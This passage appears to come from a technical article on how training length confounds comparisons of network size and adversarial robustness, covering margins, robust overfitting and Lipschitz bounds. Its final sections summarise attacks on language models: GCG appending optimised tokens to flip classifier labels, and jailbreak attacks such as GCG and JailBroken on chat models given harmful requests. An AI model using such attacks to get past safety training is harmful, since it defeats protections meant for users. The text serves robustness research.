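To study what happens after interpolation, a researcher can train each network for the same number of steps after it first fits its training data. The network that takes longer to fit then trains for more steps overall. The result can also depend on how the researcher defines fitting. A network might reach 99% training accuracy quickly and then need many more epochs to fit the last 1% of the images, so counting from 99% would give a different comparison than counting from 100%.

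Equal numbers of steps do not have equal effects either. In the invented example, 5,000 steps after the fit raise the wide network's margin by 0.056 but the narrow one's by only 0.019, because margins that depend on log t grow more slowly late in a run. The rule therefore tends to favour whichever network fits first. Training each network for the same multiple of the time it took to fit would be closer to fair. With a multiple of 3.5, their margins would be 0.703 and 0.711.

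Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, also use the first epoch with 100% training accuracy as a reference point. They argue that many measures of a trained network are fragile, meaning that small changes to training can alter them drastically while test error hardly changes. One example is the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. They trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with a learning rate of 0.01. With momentum, the network fitted the data at about epoch 27, and its path norm then slowly declined. With Adam, it fitted the data at about epoch 114, and its path norm kept rising. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the difference.

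Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam tends to inflate the scale of the scores after the fit, while gradient descent with momentum restrains it. A comparison of path norms 50 epochs after the fit would therefore partly reflect the choice of optimiser. Class stability is safer because rescaling the scores does not affect it, but it can still drift after the fit if the boundaries move.

### Equal loss

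Jiang and colleagues stopped each network when its average cross-entropy reached 0.01. A target loss controls the fit more finely than a target accuracy, because loss also depends on the network's confidence. As with a target accuracy, networks that learn slowly train for longer, so the rule can still favour narrow networks if longer training improves their margins in ways the loss doesn't measure.

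Their results suggest that training time can matter even at equal loss. Across all the settings they varied, networks that took more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, with a rank correlation of −0.26. When only the width changed, the correlation was 0.04, so the pattern may have little to do with width.

A target loss of 0.01 is hard to hit exactly. Jiang and colleagues estimated the loss from 100 random batches to save time, and the final losses varied around the target. Even these small differences had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the generalisation gap. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) kept the same target but computed the loss on the entire training set. Jiang and colleagues also discarded the networks that never reached the target, fewer than 5% of the total. Discarding runs can bias a comparison of sizes if most of the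 failures are narrow networks.

Equal loss doesn't imply equal margins on individual images. With the exponential loss, two images with logit margins of 2 and 4 have a total loss of 0.154, and so do two images with margins of 2.57 each. The average margin is 3 for the first pair and 2.57 for the second. Two networks with the same loss can therefore differ in average margin if one of them has a few hard images and many easy ones.

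### What equal loss leaves of the normalised margin

For the smoothed normalised margin of Lyu and Li, γ = log(1/J)/ρ^L, equal exponential loss removes everything except the weight norm ρ. If a narrow and a wide network have the same number of layers L and the same total loss J, the numerators are equal, and

γ_wide/γ_narrow = (ρ_narrow/ρ_wide)^L.

The network with the smaller weights has the larger smoothed margin, regardless of the shape of its decision boundaries. If the weight norms of two four-layer networks are 10 and 11, their smoothed margins differ by a factor of 1.1⁴, or about 1.46. The identity also holds almost exactly for cross-entropy once the loss is very small.

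Jiang and colleagues train to an average loss of 0.01, which is far too high for this comparison. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that average gives a total loss of 500, and log(1/500) is −6.2, so the smoothed margin is negative.

Weight norms are also hard to compare between architectures. If each weight in the 8-layer MNIST networks starts with a variance of 1 divided by the number of inputs to its layer, each hidden layer has a squared norm about equal to the width, and the output layer has one of about 10. The total norm ρ is then 32 at width 128 and 128 at width 2,048. With L = 9 layers of weights, ρ^L is about 250,000 times as large in the wide network, even though the two networks' scores start at about the same size.

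Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) correct for this in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* by dividing the norm of each layer's weights by the square root of the number of units in that layer. At the usual starting scale, the result is about 1 at any width. They also multiply the layers' norms together instead of using the norm of all the weights. This helps because doubling the weights of one ReLU layer and halving those of the next changes the total norm but not the scores or the product.

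Differences in depth are harder to correct for. Jiang and colleagues tested a measure based on the product of the layers' spectral norms, which should in theory be small in networks that generalise well. When only the depth changed, the measure's rank correlation with the generalisation gap was −0.91, so it ranked the networks in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

Batch normalisation causes another problem, because rescaling the weights before it leaves the scores unchanged. Zhang and Louis prove that, in a scale-invariant network, two training schedules can produce the same function at every step while the weights grow far larger under one of them. A measure that depends on the size of the weights can then grow by orders of magnitude with no change in test error. Jiang and colleagues reduced the problem by merging each batch normalisation layer into the convolution before it, which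 is possible after training because the layer then uses fixed averages and only scales and shifts its input.

### Setting the margin directly

Farhang and colleagues control the normalised margin instead of waiting for training to produce it. They rescale every input to the same length and train with a squared loss whose target for the correct class is a chosen number α. After every step, they rescale each layer's weights to a fixed norm. If the loss reaches zero, every training example has a normalised margin of α, and further epochs cannot raise it.

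In two-layer networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images, a larger target margin generally gave higher test accuracy, but equal margins did not guarantee equal accuracy. Farhang and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture on the same 500 MNIST images, and one of them also fit 1,000 images with random labels. Both had normalised margins of about 0.63 on the shared images, yet the network with the random labels reached a test accuracy of 35% and the other 81%.

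A researcher could use the same method to hold the normalised margin fixed while varying the width, and then measure class stability. This would test whether width increases the distance to the boundary at a given margin. It wouldn't show how width affects robustness in ordinary training, where the margin depends on width. Farhang and colleagues measured test accuracy, not distances to the boundary.

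### Equal compute

Stopping every network after the same amount of computation shows which one is most robust on a fixed budget. This rule usually favours small networks, because each training step of a large one takes more computation. In the 8-layer MNIST networks, the number of weights grows about 140-fold between widths 128 and 2,048, and the computation per step grows by roughly as much. The computation used for seven epochs at width 128 would cover about 12 steps at width 2,048, so the wide network would hardly have started to learn.

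Large networks use more compute per step, but they can make up for it by needing far fewer steps, as the transformers in *Train Large, Then Compress* did when compared by wall-clock time. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026) examines when this is possible in a simplified random-features model. In one of its three regimes, extra width saves enough steps to reach some target losses sooner at roughly the same total compute. Extra width cannot do this in another regime, or in the remaining one if the model is overparameterised. Equal compute is therefore a useful rule for choosing a network, but a poor one for isolating the effect of width on margins.

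### Training to a plateau

A margin that approaches its limit like 3/log t never stops changing, and it looks flat long before it is close to the limit. Researchers therefore can't remove the effect of training length by training every network until its margin stops changing. If a researcher in the invented example stops once doubling the training time would add less than 0.01 to the margin, both networks stop after about 1.3 million steps, with margins still 0.21 below their limits.

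The ranking at that point is correct only because both curves have the same shape. If one size improves more slowly but for longer, the rule stops it too early and favours the other. Weight decay, a falling learning rate or limited numerical precision can also cause a plateau by stopping the growth of the scores, and may do so at different points in networks of different widths. Test accuracy isn't a good substitute for the margin, since it often levels off while the margin is still growing.

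### A protocol for comparing sizes

A researcher who saves each network at many points during training doesn't have to choose one rule in advance, because the same runs show the result under most of them. For the MNIST networks of von Berg and colleagues, the procedure could look like this:

1. **Tune the learning rate at each width.** Try several rates and report how the choice affects both fitting time and class stability. Using µP, or its equivalent for the optimiser, would reduce the tuning but not replace a check. It also helps to include one shared rate, to see how much of the difference in fitting time comes from the learning rate.

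2. **Train every network well past the slowest one's fit.** Twelve epochs would give the slowest networks five epochs after the fit, as many as the fastest had in the seven-epoch control. Longer runs would show whether the ranking changes later.

3. **Save networks often at the start and less often later.** Several checkpoints per epoch for the first two epochs, then one per epoch, would capture the period in which the fastest networks fit. In longer runs, checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on suit a quantity that changes with log t.

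4. **Measure the same things at every checkpoint.** These include training accuracy, the loss on the entire training set, and class stability, with separate averages for correct and incorrect predictions. The attacks should not weaken as the scores grow, and the report should give the share of images on which they fail. Attacking 1,000 test images, as Mickisch and colleagues did, keeps the cost manageable.

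5. **Plot whole curves against both epochs and loss.** A vertical line on the first plot compares the networks at equal epochs, and one on the second compares them at equal loss. Marking where each network reaches 99% and 100% accuracy also allows comparisons at equal accuracy and after equal post-fit training.

6. **Repeat everything with several seeds.** Five seeds at five widths make 25 runs, or 300 epochs in total at one learning rate per width. The uncertainty that matters is that of the difference between widths, and runs that miss a target should stay in the plots.

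7. **Check whether the ranking survives a change of rule.** If wide networks are more stable at equal epochs, at equal loss and after equal post-fit training, then training length is unlikely to explain their advantage. If the order depends on the rule, the result should name the rule, for example "more stable after seven epochs, but less stable on reaching 99%".

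## How far do other findings about size and robustness depend on training length?

Unequal training can distort a comparison between sizes in either direction. With ordinary training, extra epochs may make a network harder to fool, as seems to have happened with the MNIST networks of von Berg and colleagues. In adversarial training, which fits a network to attacked inputs, extra epochs often make it easier to fool, and this can start sooner in larger networks. Some studies of language models fine-tune every size for the same length of time, but their results also depend on pretraining, which rarely reaches interpolation.

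### Does capacity alone help?

In 2017, Madry and colleagues measured accuracy under gradient-based attacks and argued that larger networks are more robust even after ordinary training. *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (Borji, 2022) tested a wider range of networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and reported the same conclusion. To tell whether training length contributed, we would need to know how many epochs each network was trained for and when it fitted its data, as well as its robust accuracy.

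The results of an older experiment conflict with this. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) varied the number of filters in Inception v3, an image network, and trained each size once with adversarial training and once without. Robustness rose with size throughout the range with adversarial training, but peaked at an intermediate size without it, perhaps because the largest networks had overfitted. The effect of training length can't be assessed here either, because the peak could come from size or from how far each network had got in training.

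Part of the apparent robustness benefit of width can come from attacks failing to find adversarial examples that exist. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with the same weight decay. Under PGD with an L2 radius of 1.0, the network of relative width 16 was 10.14 percentage points more accurate than the one of width 1. Correcting for two causes of attack failure reduced the difference to 0.41 points. One cause, which affected wide networks most, was a loss so close to zero that the attack had no gradient to follow.

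Training length could contribute to such failures, because when all sizes train for the same number of epochs, wide networks that fit their data sooner have more time afterward for their scores to grow. Other attacks showed less extreme gaps, so the advantage may nearly disappear only in this case.

For large pretrained image models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the average attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. The average covers random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, so it is a poor measure of the distance to the nearest boundary. Models of similar size had similar attack success rates despite different training methods, but the larger models may still have trained for longer.

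### Lipschitz constants across widths

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared networks trained close to convergence. They found that the Lipschitz constant rises with width until the network has about as many parameters as training examples, and then falls. They measured a lower bound, the steepest slope at any training image, and an upper bound, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

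The table gives the lower bound for one run of their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Width is the number of channels in the first layer, and the parameter count passes 50,000, the number of training images, between widths 11 and 12.

| Width | Steepest slope at a training image |
|---|---|
| 5 | 148 |
| 7 | 634 |
| 10 | 756 |
| 20 | 172 |
| 30 | 124 |
| 40 | 106 |

Gamba and colleagues found a similar peak, but they had randomly changed 20% of the labels. Khromov and Singh found the peak at every level of label noise they tried, including none, so it does not require noisy labels.

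Networks of every width were trained with the same learning rate, batch size and optimiser. Each CIFAR-10 network trained for at least 500 epochs, then stopped once the norm of its loss gradient had fallen to 0.01 or it had reached 5,000 epochs. The narrowest and widest networks could therefore have trained for very different numbers of epochs.

A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the whole fall. In the network of width 20, the steepest slope grew late in training roughly as the number of epochs to the power 0.29. If the same rate held at every width, ten times as many epochs would multiply the slope by 10^0.29, or about 2, but the slope at width 10 is 7.1 times the slope at width 40. The exponent may well be higher near the peak, since Gamba and colleagues found that networks barely large enough to fit their data keep getting steeper, but it would have to be about 0.85,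 three times the measured value, to account for the whole difference.

The stopping rule may also bias the comparison against the wide networks. With the usual scaling, a wider network has a larger gradient norm for the same error, so it must fit the data more closely to bring that norm down to 0.01. A closer fit usually means larger scores and steeper slopes, but the wide networks still had smaller constants.

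Epochs are a poor measure of training length when the optimiser changes. In a separate experiment, Khromov and Singh trained a fully connected network with Adam for 1,100 epochs and with stochastic gradient descent for 83,000, at which point both had the same gradient norm. The network trained with Adam had much larger Lipschitz bounds despite training for far fewer epochs, and its weights had moved further from their starting values.

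The guaranteed distance to the boundary also depends on the logit margin, which the curves don't include. The curves therefore support the idea that wide networks fit their data more smoothly, but they don't establish that the networks' boundaries are farther away. The downward trend also had an exception in very wide fully connected networks on a small digit-like dataset, where the upper bound eventually rose again.

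### When longer training makes a network less robust

Adversarial training replaces each training input with an attacked version and lowers the loss on that. For weights θ, the objective is the average over the training examples (x, y) of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ),

where δ is the attacker's change and ε the permitted radius. In practice, PGD searches for a bad δ, and the optimiser then takes a step on the altered example.

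Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training keeps improving robustness on the training set, but after a certain point robust error on the test set starts to rise. They call this robust overfitting. The table shows the share of test images that their networks got wrong under PGD, at the best epoch and at the end of training. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

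| Dataset | Largest change to each pixel | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained for 200 epochs, with tenfold cuts in the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Its best epoch came shortly after the first cut. From then to the end of training, its error on unattacked test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed the loss of robustness. With attacks limited by straight-line distance instead, robust error rose less on CIFAR-10, from 28.4% to 31.1%, but more on ImageNet, from 63.0% to 94.8%.

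Margins on training and test images can therefore move in opposite directions. More and more training images become safe at the chosen radius, while test images that were safe become vulnerable again.

Stopping early recovers most of the robustness lost to long training. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the epoch with the lowest robust error on them. For a ResNet-18, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the epoch that was best on the test set. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping also matched TRADES, a newer method whose reported advantage had depended on using an early checkpoint.

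Size and training length had separate effects when Rice and colleagues varied the width of a Wide ResNet. At every width, the final robust error was clearly worse than the best one, but the best error kept improving as the networks became wider. This is good evidence that size improves robustness, because comparing each network at its best epoch excludes the effects of training past that point.

A careless choice of epoch could reverse the ranking. At their best epochs, the Wide ResNet had a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10 and the smaller ResNet-18 had 46.7%. If the Wide ResNet were instead measured at the end of training, its error would be 51.4%, and it would look almost five points worse than the ResNet-18 at its best epoch.

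### Does size bring the overfitting forward?

Equal epochs can also disadvantage the larger network. Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet with TRADES on two learning-rate schedules. Both networks overfitted on the long schedule, but only the Wide ResNet did on the short one, which ended after 100 epochs. A comparison at the end of the short schedule understates the advantage of size, because only the larger network was past its best epoch. In the MNIST networks of von Berg and colleagues, by contrast, equal epochs probably favoured the wide ones.

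This comparison covers one pair of architectures, which also differ in depth, and small networks can overfit too. In *Generative Robust Classification* (2022), even a ResNet-18 with half the usual width overfit, although larger networks were still more robust. Showing how the onset of overfitting changes with width in convolutional and fully connected networks trained on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images would require matched runs at several widths. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2023) used a training set of that size and reported that robust accuracy usually rose quickly and then fell slowly.

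Larger networks are also more prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained with a one-step attack learns to resist that attack but not stronger ones. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a one-step method left a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, with 0% robust accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack. Changing the activation function and the first layer's stride raised the network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 47.3%.

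Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting on the training set, whereas robust overfitting appears only on new data. A study that compares sizes under one-step training needs to check for both. Otherwise, a large network might look very robust under the weak attack, or very fragile under a strong one, because of catastrophic overfitting that a better training attack would have prevented.

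### Robust overfitting without label noise

Wrong labels are one possible cause of robust overfitting, because a network that fits them has to bend its decision boundary around individual examples. Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues (2021) showed in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that robust overfitting can also happen without wrong labels.

Their simplest case is linear regression. The inputs are Gaussian, and the true answer is θ*·x for a vector θ* of length 1. The attacker may move x by a distance ε at right angles to θ*, which leaves the true answer unchanged. Let R be the average squared error of the estimate θ without an attack, and P the squared length of the part of θ at right angles to θ*. The attack adds ε√P to the size of every error, so the average squared error becomes

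R + ε²P + ε√(8RP/π).

A penalty on the length of θ weakens the attack by shrinking P, but it also raises the ordinary error R by shrinking the useful part of θ. With twice as many dimensions as training examples, the interpolating solution has R = 0.50 and P = 0.25. A penalty of strength 0.3 gives R = 0.53 and P = 0.17. At ε = 0.4, the robust error falls from 0.766 to 0.748 even though the ordinary error rises.

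Donhauser and colleagues found that the best penalty becomes stronger as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of examples. A stronger penalty roughly corresponds to stopping training earlier, so in this setting training should stop sooner for models with more spare parameters. The result doesn't transfer directly to width, because adding dimensions to a linear model also adds inputs for the attacker to change.

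In classification, the problem comes from the max-margin direction itself. Donhauser and colleagues used 1,000 examples with 8,000 inputs each, and only the first input determined the label. The attacker could change every input by 0.1. For a weight vector of length 1, this attack lowers the score by 0.1 if all the weight is on the first input, and by 0.1 × √8,000, or about 8.9, if the weight is spread evenly over all 8,000 inputs.

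Raising the smallest training margin pushes the weights towards the second pattern, because the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another in so many dimensions, and protecting all of them requires weight on many inputs. As training continued, the smallest margin under attack rose, the average margin fell, and both ordinary and robust test error increased. The same happened when the training attacks could never push an example across the true boundary, which rules out accidental label noise as the cause.

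Surprisingly, flipping some of the training labels could reduce the robust error. With enough wrong labels, no linear model can fit every attacked example, so training can't reach the solution that harms robustness. A well-chosen penalty worked better than flipping labels.

Donhauser and colleagues also trained shallow networks to tell ones from threes in MNIST, after removing doubtful images. Stopping training before convergence improved robust accuracy by at most about five percentage points, and it still helped in networks with thousands of hidden units.

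The choice of optimiser affects how harmful the limit is. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) compares bounds on robust test error for linear models. Gradient descent tends towards weights with a small Euclidean length, but attacks on individual inputs do least damage when the sum of the absolute weights is small. If only 10 of 10,000 inputs matter and each example has 10 non-zero values, the attack adds a term to the bound proportional to 10ε when the sum is kept small, and to √(10 × 10,000)ε, or 316ε, when the Euclidean length is kept small. Without an attack, the two bounds are similar. In simulations, coordinate descent, which tends towards a small sum, generalised better under attack than gradient descent.

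Networks can have poor robust accuracy even when they have enough capacity. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs. A fully connected one reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images at radius 1, meaning that a proof rules out any successful attack within that distance. Its certified accuracy on test images was much lower at every radius. Because these results are proven, a weak attack can't have inflated them. Very long training produced large input margins on the training set, but these did not carry over to new images.

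### Classifiers built from language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small straight-line distance, so studies of language models usually report the attack success rate. For a classifier, this is the share of correctly classified examples that the attack turns into errors. The rate depends on the attack's budget and on what the attacker may change, so a lower rate doesn't by itself show a larger input margin, and the margin theorems don't apply to it directly. Models still need to be compared after similar training, and their ranking may change with attack strength.

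In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, as classifiers. They trained every model for three epochs on 20,000 examples with the same learning-rate schedule. The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text and repeatedly replaces them to make the wrong label more likely.

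Larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, the attack's success rate rose between the 124-million and 6.7-billion-parameter models. Size made no clear difference on a task that compares the lengths of two words. The trends for Qwen2.5 also varied between tasks.

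The models were all fine-tuned for the same number of steps, so step count can't explain these differences. It is harder to rule out that some models trained for longer after fitting their data. All the spam classifiers labelled at least 98% of unattacked emails correctly, and the larger ones may have fitted their training data earlier in the three epochs. On the task of choosing the more helpful of two conversations, accuracy was only about 61% to 71%, so those models may not have been close to interpolation. Accuracy on new data doesn't establish how well a model fits its training set. Measuring training accuracy and attack success after each epoch would show when each model fitted its data, if it did, and whether its robustness changed afterwards.

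Large scores are less likely to make GCG fail than to make PGD fail, because GCG lowers the loss on the wrong label, and the gradient of that loss stays large until the wrong label becomes likely.

Howe and colleagues then added adversarial training. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples, put them in a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given attack success rate, so they compare well with smaller models at equal rounds and poorly at equal compute. Further rounds kept improving robustness on held-out examples, with no sign of the decline that Rice and colleagues found on images. One possible reason is that the image networks were trained on the same pictures up to 200 times.

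Two other studies don't establish the role of training length. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) measured attack success before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised attack success less in the larger GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa models. Before fine-tuning, attack success fell with size in BERT and RoBERTa but rose in GPT-2, and all the averages were between 0.42 and 0.47. Measuring each model twice accounts for differences between models that existed before fine-tuning, but two measurements can't show how the change depends on the number of fine-tuning steps.

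*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. The three models had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and trained on 26 million preference pairs. The 3-billion model was generally the most robust, but attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often against larger models. Training on the same amount of data makes the comparison more even, but we can't assess the effect of training length without knowing how many passes each model made over the data and how well it fit them.

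### Chat models and prompts

Chat models are further from the interpolation setting. They first learn to predict very large collections of text, which they don't fit perfectly, and then go through several more stages of training. When Howe and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests, attack success fell steadily with size. The researchers attribute this to safety training, from which larger models may learn more per example. The length of that training at each size isn't public, so we can't assess how much the length contributed.

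The computation needed for an attack also complicates the comparison. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters by how much an attacker achieves per unit of computation. From the smallest model to the largest, this fell by a factor of 19.7 for GCG but only 2.6 for JailBroken, an attack that uses less computation. Running the largest model takes about 14 times as much computation as running the smallest, so much of the gain against GCG could come from the extra computation per attempt rather than from a more distant decision boundary.

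Some comparisons involve no training on the task, so there is no post-fit training to equalise. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) gave 21 pretrained language models a few labelled examples in the prompt, without changing their weights, and flipped some of the labels. Models that scored below 70% with correct examples had almost no robustness to wrong labels. Above that level, robustness tended to rise with capacity, though a 3-billion-parameter model tolerated slightly more wrong labels than a 7-billion one. Differences in pretraining could still affect the comparison, especially between model families.
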